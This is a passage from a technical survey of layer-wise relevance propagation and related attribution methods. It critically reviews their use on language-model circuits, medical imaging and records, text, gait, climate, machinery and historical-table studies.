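Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran such a test with 100 pairs of prompts like the one above, on eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006 with the results of activation patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on the other models, with smaller gains for attention layers than for feed-forward layers. All the prompts followed a few similar templates, so the results are strong evidence for this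 task but much weaker evidence for others.

### Layer-wise target propagation

A more recent method, from *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), does not need the second prompt. It starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the chosen token's logit and passes this vector backwards through the network. At each layer, this gives an "effective target", the direction in which a component's output would raise the logit. A component's score is the dot product of its output and the effective target. If a head's output is (2, 1) and the effective target is (3, −1), the head scores 6 − 1 = 5.

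The method is close to AttnLRP. It uses the same approximation of the softmax, and its standard settings give half the weight to values and a quarter each to queries and keys. But the main comparison includes neither AttnLRP nor RelP, so it does not show whether the new method improves on them.

Jantsch and colleagues used relevance to rank the attention heads and feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They then measured the probability of the correct answer while removing the highest-ranked components first, and again while restoring them first. On factual sentences, the relevance ranking scored 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. The score can exceed 100 because the answer becomes more likely than in the full model when components that lower its probability are left out. On the task with two names, ranking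 by activation size did better, with 92.9 compared with 86.9 for the relevance ranking.

They also compared their scores for all 1,024 attention heads with activation patching on the names task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads with an effect, it was about 0.91. The scores are therefore useful for finding the few important heads but of little use for ranking the rest.

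The method explains a logit, not a probability, so it can miss components that make the right answer more probable by lowering the logits of other answers.

### What removing a component adds

A component's relevance, like an input feature's, does not show what the network would have computed without it. The heatmaps for the horse and the safe both highlighted a watermark, but only the interventions showed that the Fisher vector model's prediction depended on the watermark and the ImageNet network's did not.

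An intervention also needs a comparison, since removing any large part of a network does some damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits, the sets of components that are supposed to be responsible for a task. They used RelP and EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients between the two prompts, on five language models and six tasks. For each example, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components, then kept those selected in at least half of a task's examples.

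For most tasks, setting this circuit to zero lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. The exception was a Boolean logic task, where the same components scored high consistently across examples, but removing them did little more harm than removing a random set. So consistently high scores were not enough to show that the components mattered.

Li and Subramani then tested each task with the circuits of other tasks removed. With RelP, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did on average. With EAP-IG, the gap was 0.7 points. Most of these components seem to be needed for many tasks, so a high score does not show that a head or layer is specific to the task being tested. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred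 from one example to the next.

The two methods also disagreed about which components belonged to a circuit. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their components. By comparison, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. RelP's close agreement with activation patching on one task therefore does not guarantee that it finds the right circuit for another.

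Relevance can guide pruning, which permanently removes parts of a network. One can remove the components with the least relevance over a set of examples to make a model smaller, or those with high relevance for an unwanted feature to correct it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite work that used LRP-guided pruning both to compress models and to find circuits.

For compression, the result depends on the examples, because a component with no relevance in them may be essential for other inputs. Averaging can also hide a component that has a relevance of 5 in half the examples and −5 in the other half. Correction is risky because a component may also have legitimate uses. The ImageNet channel that responded to watermarks was also relevant for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it could make the network worse at recognising both. The paper on concept relevance propagation therefore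 suggests correcting such a channel only for the affected classes.

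## What has LRP shown in medical classifiers?

A medical classifier can be accurate for the wrong reason, like the horse classifier that relied on copyright tags. Medical datasets are often small, which makes an accidental pattern more likely to correlate with a diagnosis. Researchers have used LRP to look for such patterns, to check whether a model uses the known signs of a disease, and sometimes to propose new signs. Proposing a new sign requires more evidence than looking for faults, because the claim about the disease has to be correct, while a heatmap that exposes a fault only has to prompt someone to check the model again.

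### Faults in tissue classifiers

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) trained one network for each of three cancers to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images. The images came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data, and a pathologist marked the tumour areas. The researchers explained the networks with a composite of LRP-ε (ε = 1) in the last layer and the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers. The F₁ score in the table combines the share of tumour patches that the network found with the share of its tumour predictions that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

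| Cancer | Patients | Image patches | F₁ score | Single cells labelled for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin melanoma | 38 | 26,746 | 0.87 | 3,961 |
| Breast | 72 | 2,748 | 0.95 | 1,803 |
| Lung | 39 | 13,165 | 0.90 | 2,722 |

They then studied three faults in training data, two of which they created themselves:

- *Labels that describe only the central cell.* In 2,116 breast tissue images, the label depended only on the cell in the middle. The network's relevance was concentrated there, and it sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. Training on random crops spread the relevance more evenly and improved the AUC by 5%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.
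- *A coloured square.* They put a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of every cancer patch, covering 0.06% of its area. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same square, and its heatmaps highlighted the corner.
- *A missing kind of tissue.* They left dead tissue out of the melanoma training data. The resulting network gave positive average relevance to half of the dead areas they examined, as if these were cancer.

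The heatmap of a single affected image was enough to reveal each fault, whereas finding it from accuracy would have required a second labelled dataset without the fault. This is good evidence that heatmaps can expose such problems, because the cause was known in every case. But the researchers also knew where to look, and the faults were more obvious than most real ones, since perfect accuracy would have been suspicious even without a heatmap.

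Comparing the heatmaps with the labelled cells revealed a less expected problem. The researchers averaged the positive relevance around each cell and measured how well this separated cancer cells from the rest. All three networks did clearly better than random heatmaps, but the melanoma network did worst on two of its five test images. These contained lymphocytes, immune cells that often move into tumours, which had received weak positive relevance. Without these two images, the melanoma network's AUC was 0.94.

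The network may have learned to treat lymphocytes as a sign of cancer, since the two often occur together. However, the z⁺ rule tends to mark whatever the network responds to, regardless of which class is being explained, so the rule could also be responsible. Removing the lymphocytes from the images and rerunning the network would help distinguish these possibilities. Hägele and colleagues also point out that their results do not depend on LRP specifically, and other heatmaps of similarly high resolution should reveal the same faults.

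### Brain scans in Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease shrinks parts of the brain, especially the hippocampus and nearby parts of the temporal lobe, so researchers have some idea which regions a good classifier should use. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. They had 969 scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy people. The network was 87.96% accurate on 172 test scans from 30 patients and 30 healthy people.

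The researchers applied LRP-αβ, mainly with β = 0, and added up the relevance in each region of a brain atlas. Large regions naturally had the highest totals, so they also divided each region's relevance in patients by its average in healthy people. The highest ratios were in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala. The LRP maps showed far more relevance in patients than in healthy people. For comparison, the researchers also used guided backpropagation, whose maps highlighted similar regions but looked much the same for both groups.

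Conservation alone would produce much of this contrast, which Böhle and colleagues regard as an advantage of LRP. They used LRP to explain the "Alzheimer's" score in both groups, and the relevances in each map add up to roughly that score. If a patient scores 0.9 and a healthy person 0.1, the patient's map contains about nine times as much relevance, even if both maps have the same pattern. The contrast therefore partly repeats the network's classification and is not separate evidence that the map shows where the disease is.

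Differences between patients are more informative. Among correctly classified patients, LRP tended to assign more relevance to the hippocampus when it was smaller, with a correlation of −0.56 between volume and relevance. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant. But patients with a small hippocampus may simply have had higher total relevance. Using the hippocampus's share of each patient's total would remove this effect.

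### Lesions in multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis allows a more precise comparison because it leaves visible lesions that experts can outline. Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, studied 76 patients and 71 healthy people. To make up for the small sample, they first trained their network on 921 Alzheimer's scans. The Alzheimer's scans were T1-weighted, while the multiple sclerosis scans were T2-weighted, which highlights inflammation, according to Qian, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*.

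| Model | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier using only lesion volume | 88.46% | 0.946 |
| Network without the Alzheimer's scans | 71.23% | 0.855 |
| Network first trained on the Alzheimer's scans | 87.04% | 0.961 |
| The same, retrained on scans with the lesions filled in | 70.15% | 0.909 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for patients and for healthy people. The test set was only 15% of the sample, or about 22 people, so small differences between the models mean little.

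Lesions covered 0.41% of the training images but received 5.15% of the positive relevance in the test set, about 12 times their share of the area. In patients they received 9.71%. This is notable because the network was trained without information about lesions. Still, more than 90% of the positive relevance in patients lay elsewhere, some of it in the thalamus, which the disease is known to affect.

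Lesions near the back of the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) had positive relevance, meaning they counted towards the diagnosis, while many near the front or away from the ventricles had zero or negative relevance. Eitel and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to distinguish lesions by location. It may instead have learned a poor rule from a small sample, and we cannot tell which from the heatmap.

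To see what else the network could use, the researchers replaced each lesion with the average brightness of nearby healthy-looking tissue and retrained the network. It still separated the groups fairly well, and relevance moved to areas with few lesions, such as the fornix. This could reflect subtler damage from the disease, but the patients were also about five years older on average, and the filling may have left traces, mostly in patients. As with ROAR, retraining means the experiment doesn't show how much the original network relied on lesions.

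They also report that gradient × input produced very similar maps, and take this as a sign that the results are robust. But with their small ε of 0.001, LRP-ε is nearly the same calculation as gradient × input. The two differ only where a neuron's sum is negative, because the network used a smooth alternative to the ReLU. If the sum is −1, for example, LRP multiplies by 0.63 and gradient × input by 0.37. A perturbation method would have been a more independent check.

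### Is agreement with anatomy enough?

Both brain studies found relevance in regions that the medical literature links to the disease. This is reassuring, since a network that relied on the edge of the scan would have failed the comparison. However, the comparison is a weak test of whether the heatmap is faithful.

A relevance map can easily agree with earlier findings on Alzheimer's, partly because the literature is so large. Böhle and colleagues cite studies that link the disease to temporal, frontal and parietal areas, which together make up much of the brain's surface, so a map with relevance in any of them would match some earlier result. Guided backpropagation also highlighted known regions, although its maps can stay almost the same when a network's weights are randomized.

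A bright spot on the hippocampus could also mean that the network responds to its shrinkage, shape or contrast with neighbouring tissue. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a heatmap cannot show interactions, such as when a pattern in one region counts as evidence only if another region looks a certain way.

Averaging relevance maps over a group can hide large differences between patients. Böhle and colleagues picked the two patients with the most different maps from those the network had classified as having Alzheimer's with a score above 90%. One had most relevance in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, while the other had a great deal in frontal areas. The researchers suggest that the difference might reflect two subtypes of the disease, but it might also come from an error in one of the maps. Even if the average map matches the textbook pattern of Alzheimer's,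 it can't show which explanation is right for either patient.

The choice of β in the propagation rule also affects the maps. With a higher β, the Alzheimer's maps became sparser, and the correlation between relevance and hippocampal volume weakened from −0.56 at β = 0 to −0.36 at β = 1. The ten regions with the highest total relevance stayed fairly stable, but the ten with the highest ratio of relevance in patients to relevance in healthy people did not. *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity* (2021), another brain imaging study, used a much higher β of 4 because it worked well in practice. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 has inputs that contribute 3 and −2, β = 0 gives them relevances of 2 and 0, while β = 4 gives them 10 and −8.

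Böhle and colleagues see the stronger correlation at low β as support for choosing β = 0. Preferring a rule whose maps make medical sense is reasonable, but if that agreement is used to choose the rule, it is no longer independent evidence that the network has learned the disease.

A more demanding test is whether the maps help predict something new. *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* (2024) trained networks to distinguish dementia patients from healthy people, then applied them to patients with mild cognitive impairment, who may develop dementia. Combining the LRP maps with the network's own prediction improved forecasts of which patients would develop it. This suggests that the pattern of relevance contains medically useful information that a single score leaves out. However, this does not test whether the maps are faithful,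 because a map can help predict an outcome without accurately describing how the network reached its score.

### From tissue images to molecules

In the studies above, people already knew roughly what the heatmaps should show. Binder, Bockmayr and colleagues (2018), in *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy*, used LRP to predict where in a breast tumour particular molecular features occur, which cannot be seen in an ordinary tissue image.

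Laboratories often measure such features on a ground-up piece of tumour, which gives one value per patient and no location. The training data therefore consisted of tissue images and one label per molecular feature, "high" or "low". With at most 565 patients, Binder and colleagues considered the risk of overfitting too great for a deep network and used a Bag of Words model with a support vector machine, as in some of the first LRP experiments. They trained separate classifiers for more than 60,000 features, including these:

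| Feature | Number tested | Predicted better than chance | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein levels | 190 | 19 | 0.65 |
| Number of copies of a gene | 24,775 | 5,274 | 0.70 |
| Gene activity | 20,530 | 7,076 | 0.76 |
| DNA methylation (chemical tags on genes) | 19,953 | 5,946 | 0.78 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the tissue's appearance is related to many of the features, but usually only weakly. The accuracies are probably a little too high, because the researchers tried nine cut-offs between "high" and "low" for each feature and reported the best result. They tested the predictions by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the same group of patients, rather than on patients from a separate collection.

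LRP then divided each prediction among the areas of the image. The resulting map shows which tissue led the classifier to predict a high level of the molecule, though it looks like a map of where the molecule is. For example, if tumours with a high level of some protein also attract more lymphocytes, the map might highlight the lymphocytes even when only the cancer cells contain the protein.

To check this, Binder and colleagues used antibodies to stain three proteins (p53, E-cadherin and MSH2) in tumours from their own hospital's routine work. The antibody stain and the ordinary stain need separate slices of tissue, which never match exactly, so the researchers compared the images square by square rather than pixel by pixel. They tested whether the protein and a given cell type tended to occur in the same squares. The predicted and stained images showed similar patterns for all three proteins.

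This is better evidence than agreement with a textbook, because the location of the protein was measured in the same tumours. However, three proteins are a tiny fraction of the 60,000 features. The test is also coarse, because a map that highlighted all cancer cells could pass it if the protein occurs mainly in those cells. Binder and colleagues present the maps as a source of hypotheses and say that the maps do not establish a causal link.

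### Slides made of thousands of patches

The image of a whole microscope slide can contain billions of pixels, far too many for a typical network to process at once. Software cuts the image into patches, and a model combines them into one prediction. Usually only the whole slide has a label, such as "cancer", and nobody has marked which patches contain the cancer. Training a model on patches grouped under one label like this is called multiple instance learning (MIL).

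Binder and colleagues combined patches by averaging their feature vectors, but many newer models use attention, which gives each patch a weight. It is tempting to show these weights as a heatmap, but they are never negative and don't show whether a patch raised or lowered the score. In the following invented example, a patch's evidence is the score it would receive if it were the only one on the slide:

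| Patch | Attention weight | Evidence for cancer | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy gland | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Tumour | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Tumour edge | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Whole slide | 1.0 | | 0.8 |

The attention map would highlight the healthy gland, although the gland lowered the score. If LRP treats the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does in transformers, it assigns the contributions in the last column and can then pass each patch's relevance down to the pixels. As in transformers, treating the weights as constants leaves out how the patches influenced them.

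For models of this kind, Innani and colleagues recommend xMIL-LRP, a version of LRP that passes relevance through the step that combines the patches. They also warn that although LRP needs only one backward pass per patch, detailed methods like it often take hours for a whole slide, so many researchers use coarser maps.

### Predicting how patients will fare

LRP can also be applied to medical records. In *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence*, Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) trained a network on data from 15,726 patients at the University Hospital Essen, covering 38 types of cancer. The network used 350 variables, including blood tests, earlier diagnoses and body measurements from scans, to predict how long patients would survive after starting treatment.

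The concordance index measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients will die first; a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The network scored 0.762 over all patients. Averaged over cancer types, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the standard cancer stage and 0.69 for a simpler statistical model with ten variables.

LRP divided each patient's predicted risk among the variables, with positive relevance indicating a worse outlook. Most LRP rules give no relevance to an input of zero, but zero was also the average value of each blood test after rescaling. To distinguish average results from missing ones, Keyl and colleagues entered each such variable $x$ as two inputs, $x$ and $1 - x$, and set both to zero if the value was missing. An average result becomes (0, 1) and can still receive relevance, while a missing one becomes (0, 0) and receives none.

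They report that 114 of the 350 variables accounted for 90% of the absolute relevance. C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation, ranked first, followed by the thyroid hormone fT3, which they think may matter more than doctors currently assume. The relevance of one variable often depended on another, with significant interactions in 1,373 of 8,294 pairs. For example, a high CRP level counted more heavily against patients with few blood platelets.

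To validate these results, the researchers applied the approach to 3,288 lung cancer patients from clinics across the United States. For variables present in both datasets, they compared how strongly relevance rose or fell with the variable's value, and found a correlation of 0.9. For the interactions, the correlation was 0.59. This is good support for the main effects and moderate support for the interactions, but the American data contained only 18 variables, so most of the 350 variables and the findings about other cancers were not tested on independent patients.

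Replication also doesn't show that a variable affects survival. In the Essen data, a diagnosis of gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) counted in a patient's favour. Keyl and colleagues suggest that doctors may record such minor conditions mainly when a patient has no more urgent problem. They do not believe that gastritis itself helps people survive cancer. The relevance score could therefore accurately describe how the model uses the diagnosis and still mislead readers about its effect on survival. Relevance scores for treatments need the same caution, since doctors may choose a drug for patients who were already likely to do better.

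### What should a study report?

Experts disagree about how much explanation a medical model needs. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered accuracy and performance in new settings essential for AI-based tests but explainability only recommended. They take a middle position, in which high-risk uses need stronger evidence about the explanations than low-risk ones. Their review of more than 100 studies in pathology leads to several recommendations that apply to LRP:

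- Report the propagation rules and other details of the implementation.
- Measure faithfulness, for example with insertion and deletion curves, and don't judge heatmaps only by whether they look right.
- Use at least one method based on gradients or backward passes and one that alters the image, and describe where they disagree.
- Make realistic alterations, such as blurring, filling a gap with neighbouring tissue or varying the stain.
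- Compare the maps with areas that experts have marked, and check that they remain consistent across hospitals and scanners.

The older studies meet some of these recommendations. Hägele and colleagues reported their composite in full and compared the maps with thousands of labelled cells. Eitel and colleagues reported their rule and altered the images, but all their sclerosis scans came from a single scanner. Böhle and colleagues compared several settings of β but left removing important brain regions to future work. According to Innani and colleagues, only a few pathology studies combine tests of whether the highlighted areas affect the prediction, whether they correspond to medical concepts, and whether the maps hold up at other hospitals.

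### Do heatmaps help doctors?

A faithful heatmap may still not help a doctor. Keyl and colleagues designed a "clinician's guide" that shows how each variable raised or lowered a patient's predicted risk. In one example, a patient had a high CRP level, which would normally call for closer monitoring, but it did not raise the model's predicted risk, possibly because of the patient's other blood values. This could inform a doctor or falsely reassure them. The study compared the model's predictions with actual survival but did not measure how the guide affected doctors' decisions.

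The tissue and brain studies also evaluated models and maps, not the decisions of people using them. Innani and colleagues call for studies of how pathologists use explanations in their daily work, where they often have to switch between the slide viewer and a separate program. They also cite Ghassemi and others, who argue that current explanation methods often offer false hope for decisions about individual patients.

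To test directly whether heatmaps help doctors, researchers could give some doctors only the model's prediction and others the prediction with a heatmap, then compare their diagnoses. The test should include many cases in which the model is wrong. A heatmap is useful if it helps doctors notice these errors, but a plausible one could also make a wrong prediction more convincing.

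## What has LRP shown in text, movement, climate and other fields?

Medical researchers usually have to compare heatmaps with anatomy because nobody knows what the correct heatmap of a brain scan looks like. Some other fields allow stricter checks. Researchers can delete a word from a text and run the classifier again, or generate synthetic climate data in which the contribution of every patch of ocean is known.

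### Two text classifiers with the same accuracy

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, trained two classifiers to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, using 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. The first, a linear support vector machine (SVM), gives each of 70,631 words a weight for every topic. To score a topic, it multiplies each word's weight by how often the word occurs in the post, with rare words counting more, and adds up the results. The second, a convolutional network, processes two neighbouring words at a time. Each word is represented by 300 numbers from word2vec, an earlier model that gives similar numbers to words with similar meanings. The SVM was 80.10% accurate and the network 80.19%.

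For the SVM, LRP multiplies each word's weight by its value and adds an equal share of the bias. For the network, Arras and colleagues used the proportional rule with ε = 0.01, also shared the biases equally, and added up the relevance of each word's 300 numbers.

The scores showed that the two models used different evidence. The SVM's 20 most relevant words for the space topic included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". In the training data, 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in space posts, presumably because a frequent contributor had that name. In one post, "the" and "of" also had high relevance for the SVM, and "sickness" counted as evidence against the medical topic. The network's most relevant words were mostly related to the topic, and some of them never occurred in the training posts. For example, "weightlessness" counted towards space because word2vec had placed it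 near related words, but it had no effect on the SVM.

The SVM really did use the names. They are not a fault in LRP, because its decomposition of a linear model is exact except for how it shares out the bias. The SVM's accuracy might fall on posts by other people, but a test set with the same contributors would not reveal this.

To check the relevance scores, Arras and colleagues deleted up to 50 words from each of 4,963 longer posts. When they started with the most relevant words in correctly classified posts, accuracy fell faster with LRP than with squared gradients or a random order. In misclassified posts, they started with the words that had the most negative relevance for the correct topic. Accuracy rose most with LRP, which supports its negative scores as well as its positive ones. Squared gradients can't be negative, so their lowest scores only mark words with little effect.

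A further test is less convincing. Arras and colleagues weighted the words in each post by relevance, combined them into one vector per post, and classified the vectors by their nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 80.8% with the network's relevances and 79.8% with the SVM's, and they concluded that the network had more "explanatory power". But they had computed the relevances for the topic each model predicted, so the vectors may partly encode that prediction. The test measures how useful the scores are for classifying posts, not how faithful they are to the model.

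### Recognising people by their walk

For *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (2019), Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked 57 healthy adults to walk barefoot along a 10-metre path 20 times. Force plates measured how each foot pushed against the ground, and infrared cameras tracked markers on the body to measure joint angles. The team then tested whether models could identify a person from a single stride. Random guesses would be right less than 2% of the time.

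| Model | Accuracy from ground forces | Accuracy from leg joint angles | Variation of relevance, ground forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 95.4% | 100.0% | 4.31 |
| Linear SVM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.31 |
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.30 |

The last column shows how much the relevance scores varied across a person's 20 walks, relative to the size of the scores. The linear network's scores varied far more than the SVM's, although both models are linear and accurate. The stability of the explanations therefore depended on how the model had learned its weights, not only on the type of model.

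The relevant features differed from person to person. For one participant, the convolutional network relied on how the ankles extended just before each foot left the ground, and on how the right knee and hip bent as the foot landed. The vertical force at the end of ground contact was also highly relevant. For another, the strongest evidence was the sideways force about 10% of the way through the stride. Of the six people whose joint angles the paper plots, only one was identified mainly by movement while the foot was in the air. Relevance tended to be similar for the left and right sides of the body.

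Most models highlighted similar features for the same person, which makes an accidental pattern in one heatmap less likely. However, Horst and colleagues did not test whether changing the relevant features changed the prediction. They added noise to the inputs, but in random order, which tests the model's robustness and not the heatmap.

All 20 walks also came from one session. If an assistant placed a knee marker slightly too high, the error would affect every walk and could help identify the person from the joint angles. The ground forces don't depend on the markers, so the high accuracy of identifying people from those forces is stronger evidence that people walk differently.

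Horst and colleagues suggest that therapists could use these personal signatures to plan treatment. But the scores show how someone differs from the other 56 participants, who were all healthy, so an unusual ankle movement is not necessarily a problem.

### Why regression needs care

The text and gait models classified their inputs, but many scientific models perform regression, predicting a quantity such as temperature. LRP then divides that quantity among the inputs, so the explanation depends on the zero point of the units used.

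Suppose a linear model predicts 15.4 °C from a bias of 14 and two inputs that contribute 1 and 0.4. If the bias keeps its own relevance, the inputs have relevances of 1 and 0.4. If the inputs share the bias equally, as in the text study, their relevances are 8 and 7.4. In kelvin, the same prediction is 288.55, and sharing the bias equally gives relevances of about 144.6 and 144.0. The first input contributes two and a half times as much as the second, but the heatmap shows almost no difference between them.

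A regression output can also be negative. If two inputs contribute 2 and −7, the prediction is −5. Applied at the output, the z⁺ rule gives the whole −5 to the first input, even though that input raised the prediction. This is less of a problem in classification, where researchers usually explain the positive logit of the winning class.

Higgs and colleagues stress that each baseline, or zero point, corresponds to a different question. They describe a climate study by Mamalakis and others (2023), which used Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP to explain a network's temperature predictions. With a baseline of zero, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than that period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. LRP users make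 a similar choice when they select a propagation rule and scale the data.

The choice of rule should therefore depend on the question. An explanation of an ordinary temperature forecast should include both warming and cooling influences, so a rule that ignores negative contributions, such as the z⁺ rule, is a poor choice. But Higgs and colleagues consider the z⁺ rule reasonable in a study by Hilburn and others, whose network estimated radar reflectivity. That output is never negative, and the researchers were mainly interested in extreme values.

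### A climate with known causes

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a dataset for which they could calculate the correct scores. They generated a million maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each, using correlations from real observations. An invented regional climate variable was the sum of one function per grid point:

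$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}) \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

Each function had straight pieces with different slopes, so warm and cold anomalies could have unequal effects. With a zero baseline, the correct score for grid point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. They trained a fully connected network on 900,000 of the maps and kept 100,000 for testing. They used so much data because the comparison is fair only if the network has learned the function almost perfectly.

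A smaller function of the same kind shows how the methods can differ. Let $f = x_1 + 2\max(0, x_1 - 1) - 1.5x_2$, with both inputs equal to 2. The first input contributes 4 and the second −3, so the output is 1.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct contribution | 4 | −3 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1.5 |
| LRP-0 | 6 | −3 |
| z⁺ rule throughout | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 4 | −3 |

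LRP-0 gives the first input too much relevance because the bias inside the ReLU receives the remaining −2. The z⁺ rule hides the second input's effect, and Higgs and colleagues cite the benchmark for this loss of opposing evidence. Integrated Gradients is exactly right, as it would be for any sum of separate functions that the network has learned perfectly. The benchmark's definition of a correct score therefore favours methods that measure change from the same baseline as the definition. It also leaves out interactions between locations, which are common in real climates. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* extends the approach to a classification task for convolutional networks.

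Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, whose three variables interact. Their network's short-term forecasts of the system's state explained 99.99% of the variation. They calculated three references from the system's equations, without using the network: the true derivatives, the derivatives multiplied by the current state, and the derivatives averaged along a path from a baseline and multiplied by the state's distance from that baseline. The second reference corresponds to gradient × input and LRP.

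Except for the z⁺ rule, the methods agreed well with their own references, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 for the size of the scores. Correlations with a reference for a different question were only 0.19 to 0.33. A method that agrees poorly with a single "truth" may therefore be measuring something else.

The explanations agreed least with the physics where the network forecast best. In stable regions, small errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong dependence on its inputs. A heatmap that contradicts the physics may therefore describe the network correctly. However, the second reference comes from applying the gradient × input formula to the true equations, so agreement with it can't show that gradient × input gives the best explanation.

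### How long will a bearing last?

Engineers use regression to predict how long a machine part will last. In *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, Razzaq and Zhao (2025) trained a network on vibrations from ball and roller bearings that ran until they failed. One branch received a picture of the horizontal vibration, and the other received seven statistics of the vertical vibration, including its energy and standard deviation. The mean error was 0.041 for one test bearing under the training conditions and 0.128 for a bearing running at a different speed and load.

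Razzaq and Zhao used LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, LRP-ε in the final linear layers and simplified rules elsewhere. The heatmaps highlighted peaks and fluctuations in the picture, and the standard deviation was the most relevant statistic. Both are plausible signs of wear, and they conclude that the network relies on physically meaningful features.

The evidence for this is weak, because the heatmaps were judged only by eye. Some of the published rules also don't conserve relevance. At an activation function, the formula multiplies the relevance by the activation, so a neuron with a relevance of 2 and an activation of 3 passes on 6. The rule for the recurrent layers uses the size of the weights but not the input values, so a feature can receive relevance even when its value is zero. A simple check would be to replace the standard deviation with that of a new bearing and see how much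 the predicted lifetime changes.

Measuring relevance from zero causes another difficulty. Suppose a new bearing lasts 100 hours and the network predicts that a worn one has 5 hours left. LRP divides those 5 hours among the inputs, but an engineer wants to know why the other 95 are gone. As the bearing approaches failure, the total relevance approaches zero, just when an explanation would be most useful. Explaining the difference from a new bearing would avoid this.

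### Relevance for pairs and paths

Scoring each input separately can't show that two inputs matter only in combination. This is a serious limitation for models that compare two documents, because explaining their output requires showing which parts of one document match which parts of the other.

BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced, scores pairs of inputs. The model turns each document into a vector, and the similarity is the dot product of the two vectors. As *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes, BiLRP runs LRP separately for every component $m$ of both vectors and then combines the results:

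$$R_{ij} = \sum_m R_i^{(m)} \, R_j'^{(m)}$$

Suppose two pages have the vectors (3, 2) and (2, 1), so their similarity is 6 + 2 = 8. If the first component comes entirely from a column of numbers on each page and the second entirely from the heading, the two columns together have a relevance of 6 and the two headings together have a relevance of 2, so three quarters of the similarity is due to the numbers.

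In *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2023) applied this to 359 editions of astronomy textbooks from 1472 to 1650. About 10,000 of the 76,000 pages contain numerical tables, too many for historians to compare by hand. They trained a network on a few hundred labelled examples to recognise single digits. Fixed rules then combined neighbouring digits into pairs, such as "25", and counted the pairs on each page. On fully annotated pages, these counts had an average correlation of 0.84 to 0.93 with the true counts, depending on how many digits the page contained.

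Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to check which pixels made two tables similar, since the model might have been matching pages by their typeface or layout. The historical findings came from grouping the tables, which showed that tables with many numbers became much less varied between 1540 and 1560. When the researchers removed a group of tables from books by the French royal mathematician Oronce Finé, the drop disappeared, so his frequent new editions were the main cause.

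GNN-LRP scores paths through a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. In each layer, a graph neural network updates every atom using information from its neighbours. GNN-LRP picks one atom per layer and keeps only the relevance that passes through it, much as concept relevance propagation does with channels. This gives the relevance of one path, for example from a carbon atom through an oxygen atom to a hydrogen atom. The number of paths grows quickly with the number of layers. If every atom receives information from itself and three neighbours, three layers produce 64 paths to each atom.

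### What the successful uses had in common

LRP was most useful where the inputs already had a clear meaning. Once LRP had marked "henry" as relevant, the obvious next step was to count where the name occurred, and that count explained the SVM's behaviour. A bright patch in a picture of a vibration is harder to turn into a testable claim.

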